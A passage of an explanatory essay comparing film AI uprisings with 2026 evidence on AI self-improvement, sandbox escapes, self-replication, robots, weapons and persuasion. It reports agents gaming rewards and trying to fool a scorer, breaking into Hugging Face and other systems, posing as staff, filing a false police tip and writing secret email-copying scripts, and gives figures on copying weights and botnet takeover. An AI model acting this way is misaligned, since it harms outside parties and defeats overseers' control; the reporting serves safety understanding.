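On these figures the loop was still too weak, even with a fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues think is an overestimate. They stress that the inputs are very rough and that the gain per index point has been growing. By the same method, the twelvefold gain reported to METR would pass the threshold if it had come from fewer than about 17 index points. Because that gain is also self-reported, it justifies repeating the calculation with better data, but not concluding that the threshold has been crossed.

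*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking more than benchmarks, including the share of a developer's research spending that goes on capital. This data would help, but for now outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out.

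### Time horizons

Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic says the horizon now doubles roughly every four months instead of every seven, which means it grows about eightfold a year, up from 3.3-fold.

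A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on 12-hour tasks, and the tasks that METR can set and score tend to be tidier than ordinary work, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace someone for 12 hours. The test also has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well, which makes the trend least reliable for them. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

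A faster trend also doesn't show that self-improvement caused the speedup. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimates the growth at about ten times a year but predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. They can't keep increasing it at the same rate once it takes up a large share of their budgets.

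### Fast and slow forecasts

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a leading company automates its own research and by the end of 2027 has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Zvi thinks METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario.

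| Source | When made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | Median of three years to human-level general AI, with slower growth in time horizons first |
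| Experts surveyed by METR | August 2025 | 20% chance that growth in effective compute triples by 2029 |
| Superforecasters surveyed by METR | August 2025 | 8% chance of the same |

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events. The forecasts concern different events, so they do not directly conflict. Cotra's describes what would follow if a recent trend continued to compound, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will.

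Some sceptical analyses from earlier in 2026 now look less convincing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview's jump in capability came largely from bigger or better pretraining and might be temporary. METR's finding that training compute had not grown unusually fast counts against bigger pretraining alone as the explanation.

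The stronger reasons to expect slower progress are that a doubling in speed over one year might not be repeated, and that the remaining work might depend on judgement, data or chips that AI can't easily supply. Governments or developers could also slow progress deliberately, as OpenAI did when it paused some training in 2026. Dates in the next two or three years are now plausible enough to take seriously, but they depend on a feedback loop that nobody has yet measured well.

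### A model that edits itself

The experiment closest to Ultron's solitary upgrades appeared in November 2026. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave an openly available 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, some graded mathematics answers and a Python workspace with training tools switched off. The model could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model submitted three edits in eight sessions. The best raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent.

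In this real case, a model changed its own weights in only a few hours on one chip. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Other researchers had not yet reproduced the result.

Agents can also improve the software around a model. In July 2026, the start-up Weco described AIDE², in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code. The result beat a version that engineers had worked on for two years. The process kept seven successive improvements, according to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Weco did not show that the improved agent was better at making further improvements, which would make the process recursive. Some of the apparent speed-ups were fake, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes, which means the agent had found ways to hack the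 reward.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a useful test for recursive self-improvement. A system should help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this should continue over several generations. Wen's review of the research, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes become better at making the next ones. The studies do not yet show improvement that reliably accelerates.

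The uprising plot is therefore right that AI can help build better AI, and this already seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress at one company. It is wrong about the lone machine that transforms itself in minutes. Thousands of agents and a large human staff produce each new Claude, using a fortune in chips, and the result is a different model, so the old one gains nothing from the work. If the old model wanted to preserve its own goals, as Omohundro's theory suggests a capable agent might, it would have a reason to hesitate to help, since its successor might not share them.

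## Escape and copying across networks

Ultron's escape through the internet in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) combines three steps that would be separate for a real AI system. The system would have to act on computers outside the environment its operators gave it, copy its weights to one of them, and keep the copy running there unattended, which takes hardware, electricity and a way to avoid removal.

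In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted on outside computers without permission. By December, nobody had publicly confirmed that a model had copied its own weights out of its developer's control, or that a copy had survived by itself on other people's machines, although researchers had produced partial versions of both in laboratories. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly classifies breaking into systems and breaking out of test environments as having already happened, and full escape as hypothetical.

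### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof of success. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release, carried out most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

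Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the trouble started with tasks that were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages, and on July 8 one of them turned part of the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

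Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and concluded that the scoring program would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They spent the next few days trying to understand or fool that check. On July 11, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently hoping that records of other test runs would show how the scoring program worked.

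Over the next two days, the agents ran commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live dataset service. They obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents wanted to fool, so the flags from the first few hours would have passed.

The agents' aim is still somewhat disputed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and OpenAI's report also says they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions. METR thinks learning about the scorer mattered more. Its version is more convincing, because it rests on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and many agents were already sure their task had no solution.

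Nobody involved attributes the attack to hostility. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also claimed that the AI didn't know it was hacking, but METR's evidence contradicts this. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because they expected the results to help the group. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, as long as the others could learn from them. A system that cared mainly about its own survival or score would not have behaved like this.

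OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority ever used the board. But of the 533 agents METR counted as active on it when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. An average over all the runs would therefore have made the behaviour look rare, even though almost all the agents in contact with one another took part.

The three people on METR's investigation had far too many long records to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

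### How long it took to notice

People could have stopped the agents earlier. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an earlier ExploitGym run and decided the run could continue. A few days later, agents overloaded the software store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7, the day before the new message board appeared.

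Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

By then, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research computing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called this a significant loss of control in a speech reported by the Hindustan Times in *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI did lose control at least temporarily, since for a time it did not know what its agents were doing. Once it found out, it could end the runs, delete the accounts the agents had created and secure the weights.

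This was possible because only the agents' commands had reached Hugging Face, while the weights had stayed on OpenAI's servers. When many runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, the attack lost all the main coordinators METR had identified, and activity dropped sharply. In the film, Tony Stark cannot stop Ultron by unplugging a machine.

But some of the agents' work outlasted them. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access.

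### Other incidents on real systems

Several other companies had smaller incidents. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists the first four in this table, and AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes the last.

| When in 2026 | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April to July | Claude (Anthropic) | Models got online from a misconfigured test environment and entered the systems of three organisations |
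| May | Gemini (Google) | A model got online from a misconfigured sandbox and broke into the systems of three companies |
| June | An OpenAI research agent | It accessed an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
| July | An Anthropic model | It sent the Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a homicide |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon, according to the company running the test | About 40 agents tried to get into private parts of Epoch AI's website |

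Submitting the false tip required no break-in, since anyone can fill in a public form. An agent can do harm outside its environment with only the access an ordinary visitor has.

A different kind of case occurred at Meta in March. According to press reports, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an AI agent posted a wrong answer without the approval of the engineer using it. The employee followed the advice and for about two hours exposed sensitive data to colleagues who should not have seen it. The agent did not escape or expose the data itself.

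*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident during the UK AI Security Institute's own cyber tests, which involved 122 runs, in which some agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. Moody also describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki in the spring to share notes on their tasks, and edited it under a name made to look like an administrator's. He objects to calling any of this "going rogue", which he considers a misleading comparison with people. The objection is reasonable, because the word "rogue" suggests that an agent has abandoned its task, while in most of these cases the agents were pursuing the task, or the score for it, by means that nobody had approved.

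The October case shows this most clearly. Trajectory Labs, a research company, told its agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Epoch AI noticed the agents visiting its site and set up a test page and a message line for them. In three hours, it counted 36,411 requests to the test page, 487 messages and more than 200 attempts to reach its records of evaluations. Some agents posed as Epoch AI staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site. Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model they were using.

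Impossible tasks also caused the trouble at OpenAI in both May and July. In May, an agent that could not open the files it needed made the first attempt to get past the software store. An agent trained to persist is an obvious candidate for this behaviour when it has no legitimate way to finish. Developers can reduce the risk by letting agents report that a task can't be done and rewarding them for doing so. They can also check test environments more carefully, as misconfiguration was the immediate cause of the Anthropic case and Google's May case.

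The companies have not published how many comparable runs went normally, so the rate of such incidents is unknown. The incidents also vary in seriousness. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

People also blame AI for failures it probably did not cause. In November, computer problems affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation authority within a short time. The Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

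### Skill at attacking networks

The incidents show that agents can get into some systems, often poorly protected ones. Controlled tests give a better idea of how skilled they are. The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

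The steps have to work in sequence, so long attacks are much harder than short ones. If an agent had a 95 per cent chance of completing each step and could not retry, it would finish all 32 only about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). At 99 per cent per step, it would finish about 72 per cent of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Real agents can often retry, which raises their chance of finishing above these figures.

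Nobody defended the simulated network, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test is good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but it does not show that the same model could take over a bank. It also provides little evidence about copying, because a network that an agent fully controls may not include a computer that can run the agent.

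### How much there is to copy

A model cannot normally read its own weights, any more than a person can read their own brain cells. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent with access to the file that contains them could still copy it, as any other program could. The main difficulties are therefore reaching the file, moving it and finding somewhere to run the model.

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion weights. At one byte each, that makes 1.05 terabytes. A byte is eight bits, so over a connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the transfer takes:

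1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,400 seconds, or 2 hours 20 minutes

The same calculation for two smaller models, also at one byte per weight, gives very different times:

| Model | Weights | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 2 hours 20 minutes | 23 hours 20 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 122 GB | 16 minutes | 2 hours 43 minutes |
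| Gemma4-26B | 26 billion | 26 GB | 3.5 minutes | 35 minutes |

Storing each weight in half a byte would halve these figures, usually at some cost in quality.

Transferring a model is easier than running it. To run at a useful speed, the whole model has to fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Mistral Large 4 needs more than a terabyte of this memory. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which holds the weights and leaves 78 gigabytes for everything else. It would take 44 gaming computers with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory each to hold the model, and they would have to pass data to one another for every token.

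A model of this size would need a data-centre server, so it could not hide in ordinary computers the way a virus does. Whoever pays for the server would probably notice it running at full load. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would create suspicious traffic. One of them thinks that a model as powerful as Mythos needs so many resources that it could not currently replicate itself.

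An agent can act through computers too small to hold its weights. A program of a few kilobytes can carry out instructions on an ordinary computer and send back the results, while the model that writes the instructions runs somewhere else. This is roughly how the agents controlled the machines at Hugging Face. Ultron could therefore seem to be everywhere while existing in only one place, and people could stop him by finding it.

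### Replication in the laboratory

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench divides replication into stages: getting resources such as money and servers, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on another computer and keeping the copy running. The institute reported that the best models' success rate on such skills rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. It cautioned that the tasks were simplified and that passing them did not mean a model could replicate itself under real conditions. This is partly because, as with the 32-step attack, a model must succeed at every stage. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

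Newer experiments connect the stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research told agents to break into a vulnerable server on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the program that runs it as an agent. The agents had to find the weakness themselves and received no help at any stage.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Success rate |
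|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 6 to 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |

A successful copy could then attack the next server. The rate rose quickly from one generation to the next. The rate for the older Claude Opus 4 was only 6 per cent, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*.

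The experiment behind the 81 per cent figure shows that a frontier model has the skills to install a model on a hacked machine when the weights are within reach. It provides no evidence about whether Claude would try this without instructions. Claude was also not copying itself. To do that, it would first have had to break into Anthropic's servers, where its weights were stored.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, mostly from the University of Toronto, built a worm that comes closer to operating independently. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. Ordinary worms exploit predetermined weaknesses, so people can stop them by repairing those weaknesses. This one ran openly available language models on the machines it had taken over and used the models to devise a new attack for each target. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, puts its overall success rate at about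 37 per cent and notes that the researchers had given it tools to help with the copying. The worm ran on a closed network of Linux, Windows and household devices.

An AI can also spread self-copying code without copying its own weights. In another Anthropic experiment, three agents running on the same Claude model had conflicting instructions for rewriting one shared program. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the agents released self-copying malware against one another. The malware was a small program that Claude had written, and the model itself was not copied.

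*Self-Replicating Language Models* describes an unusual approach in which small models reproduce without copying their files. Each model writes the code and training material for building a successor, which can then do the same. These models have at most 1.2 million weights, nearly a million times fewer than Mistral Large 4. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it could hardly train its own replacement in secret.

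### Surviving unattended

In the original RepliBench evaluation, models could start up rented servers, but they had trouble with identity checks and with installations that had to keep working. Server companies want to know who their customers are and how they will pay. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* argues that the need to pay is not an absolute barrier, because an agent might use hacked machines or accounts that people have already given it. But the owner of a hacked server can switch it off or wipe it.

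A copy could also avoid servers and spread across cheap devices that hardly anyone watches. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this idea at Anthropic by splitting Gemma4-26B across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, $825 in all. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules*, 2026). At that speed, a 500-token reply would take more than 20 minutes, and a 100,000-token agent task would take about three days.

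They separately tested whether models could spread through a simulated network of eight such devices. GLM-5.2, a much more capable open model, reached all eight in four of five trials. The devices had no password protection, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on what would happen in reality. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

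The model that could spread was therefore too large to run on the boxes, and the smaller models that could run on them were not yet good enough to spread. Zhou and Freeman predicted in October that small models would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. If devices became better protected, small models would have to exceed that level to spread. Still, small models have been improving quickly, and cheap devices have been vulnerable for years. Kimwolf, a network of hacked devices that used no AI, infected more than two million of them, mostly Android TV boxes.

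A population of such copies would have no central point to switch off, which makes it more like Ultron than anything in the incidents of 2026 was. But it would grow slowly, taking days to double, and people have cleaned up similar infections before. When internet providers quarantined customers with devices infected by Mirai, an earlier piece of malware, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when customers received no notification.

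A copy might survive more easily inside an AI company, according to Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the report that Albeu relays. The hardware, software and weights are already there, and one more job on thousands of chips does not stand out much. METR studied the possibility with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and concluded in May that models could already start small unauthorised deployments inside such companies, as Wiblin explains. METR was judging the models' ability and opportunity, and its conclusion does not mean that such a deployment has happened. Events at OpenAI two months later make the conclusion more credible, because agents there held administrator access that the company had not noticed.

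In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents like those at OpenAI could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a lasting network of hacked computers. Even a very large model could do this in principle, because the hacked computers would only have to carry out its instructions. But if the model ran in one data centre, the botnet would stop receiving instructions when the operator shut the model down. To survive a shutdown, the agents would also have to move the model's weights to other hardware that could run them, and keep that hardware running after people started looking for it.

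## Robot bodies, weapons and physical power

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, Ultron needs only an abandoned base to build himself a better body and a force of drones. A real robot army would need far more, because even a secret factory depends on deliveries from other factories, which depend on mines, power stations and ports, and people work in all of them.

| What the army needs | Who provides it now |
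|---|---|
| Robots that work unsupervised | Engineers who set up each job, and staff who step in when a robot fails |
| Factories | Assembly workers, and suppliers of thousands of different parts |
| Chips | Staff at a few highly specialised plants, many of them in Taiwan |
| Electricity | Grid operators, fuel suppliers and repair crews |
| Repair | Technicians who find faults and replace worn joints, motors and batteries |
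| Raw materials | Miners, refiners and shippers in many countries |

An AI that wiped out humanity while it still relied on human workers would soon lose its power supply. If it had long-term goals and planned well, it would have an instrumental reason to keep people alive and working until machines could replace them. This dependence gives people some protection, but less with every job they automate. How long the protection lasts depends largely on how good general-purpose robots become.

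### Robots in 2026

Manufacturers now mass-produce humanoid robots, although estimates of the numbers differ widely. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) puts shipments at just over 22,000 for the first half of 2026. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 from China alone. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a humanoid robot. Either would be a steep rise from 2025, when 13,317 were shipped in the whole year, according to *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (International Business Times, 2026). The Shanghai manufacturer AGIBOT (2026) says it took nearly two years to build its first 1,000 robots, but only three months to go from 5,000 to 10,000.

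Many of these robots guide visitors around showrooms or do one narrow job in a factory. At a car-parts manufacturer, AGIBOT claims a success rate above 99 per cent on an assembly task that takes as little as 12.97 seconds. At that speed, a robot completes about 277 cycles an hour, so a 1 per cent failure rate would leave someone to deal with nearly three failures an hour.

Figures for hours of work are harder to interpret. In an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the American company Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 robot-hours, according to International Business Times. That averages about 26 robot-hours a week, and it is not clear how often staff had to help. Two newer humanoids, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and 1X's NEO, run for about four hours on a charge.

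Robots do worse when the task or the objects are new. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes VLAct, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. It succeeded in 92.5 per cent of short one-armed tasks of a kind it had trained on, but in only 72 per cent of tasks that needed two arms to work together. On longer tasks with unfamiliar objects it scored 82.5 per cent, against 47.5 per cent for a comparison model. That score gives credit for each completed step, so the robot finished fewer than 82.5 per cent of these tasks. Each task had only ten trials.

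*World Action Planner* (2026) tested a real robot on tasks that nobody had demonstrated to it. A conventional trained controller never succeeded, a planner that used a vision-language model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and the paper's new method succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The new method uses a "world model", which predicts what the cameras would show after a proposed movement, so the robot can compare several plans before it moves. This is rapid progress, but a robot that fails about a third of the time at simple handling tasks can't run a factory by itself.

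Software agents have advanced much further than robots, partly because it is easier for them to practise. A coding agent can make thousands of attempts at once, and a program can check each one in seconds and undo the failures. A robot has to practise in real time, wears out and sometimes breaks what it is handling. Developers also have no collection of recorded movements comparable to the text on the internet. Simulations and better software could narrow the gap.

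### Weapons that people hand over

Governments put Colossus and Skynet in charge of existing weapons, so neither has to build or steal an army. Real armed forces give software a growing role in choosing targets, which is a less drastic step.

Israel has used two such systems in its recent wars. Gospel, introduced in 2021, searches large amounts of intelligence data and suggests targets for strikes. Lavender narrows lists of potential targets, including people. An intelligence officer who used the systems told the Associated Press (AP) that Lavender ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. In the AP report, which WTOP carried in July 2026, the Israeli military says analysts independently examine the targets with senior officers and weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians.

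The value of such a review depends on how much time analysts have and how often they overrule the machine. Even a fairly accurate system can produce a very inaccurate list. In an invented example, 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are militants, and a system flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. It flags 900 militants and 4,950 other people, so only about 15 per cent of the names are correct. A careful analyst could remove most of the mistakes, but one with only a few seconds per name might approve nearly the whole list, even though a person would still be making every decision.

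Autonomous drones can remove even that step. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* cites activists who say that drones able to strike without a human decision have already appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widely used. A drone's autonomy can range from following a target that its operator has picked to searching an area and selecting one without the operator.

Countries have discussed these weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks take place under a convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

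According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. Many of them could agree on a treaty in another forum, but it would not bind the military powers that refused to sign.

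Governments have gone a little further on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about their use, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in 2024. These are political promises that no inspectors check. A president could also keep the final decision but rely on an AI's account of what the enemy is doing.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

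Some researchers have tested how language models behave as national leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Payne, who works at King's College London, ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each turn worked like this:

1. Each model assessed the situation and judged whether its opponent usually did what it said.
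2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them more extreme.

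Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, appeared in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
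| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule then escalated to all-out war. GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed the most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it usually avoided nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of them. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem much more cautious than it was.

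No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules may explain a lot of it. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, and a big enough lead won the game outright. A real leader who starts a nuclear war may lose a capital city, but a player in this game could win by starting one. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so they may not be the only reason GPT-5.2 changed. The 21 games are also too few to give precise rates.

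Payne had no human players for comparison, but an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did. Payne reports that the language models in that study were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The study dates from 2024, so its models are now old.

Models also respond differently depending on how researchers present the choice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that, during preparation for its test, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A military planning tool might well present a strike as one option on a list, which is closer to the game than to the direct question. A model's refusal in a chat window is therefore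 weak evidence that it would refuse in such a tool.

These experiments suggest that a model could help start a war without rebelling, by escalating a conflict while doing its assigned job for a government.

### Power without a robot army

Many people who worry about an AI takeover don't expect robots to play a large part in it. They argue that an AI could get people to do the physical work by persuading them, paying them or controlling software they rely on. Those people might not know they were working for a machine. A virus is another possible route, because it copies itself and can do enormous harm without a factory.

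Of these routes, software has the best evidence, because agents have already broken into real companies' computers. An AI with money could hire people online, but it would first need an account it could keep using, and earlier models had trouble with identity checks. Researchers have now run large experiments on persuasion and biology.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mainly from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. They asked people how far they agreed with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and answered again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points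 further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped to choose the topics and could win up to £1,000.

In a separate test, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly because it could provide more information. It wrote 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The AI tended to be more persuasive when it made more claims, whether or not they were true, and participants were poor at noticing the false ones.

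Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers, and attention is much harder to get outside a study. Talking with a million people for 14 minutes each would take more than 230,000 hours of their time.

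An AI might not have to persuade a million people, however. If it needed only one employee to approve a payment or share a password, it would not matter if the effect later wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could influence the people responsible for checking it. We can't infer from their experiments how likely this is, because changing your mind about a policy or giving away a few pence is much easier than breaking your employer's rules.

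Biology requires practical skill as well as information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave all of them internet access. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that represent the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is common in gene therapy and is not known to cause disease.

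Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and people with AI generally got further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

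The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and an AI that could hire or deceive a trained biologist would not need a beginner. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which someone working in secret would first have to find or build. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

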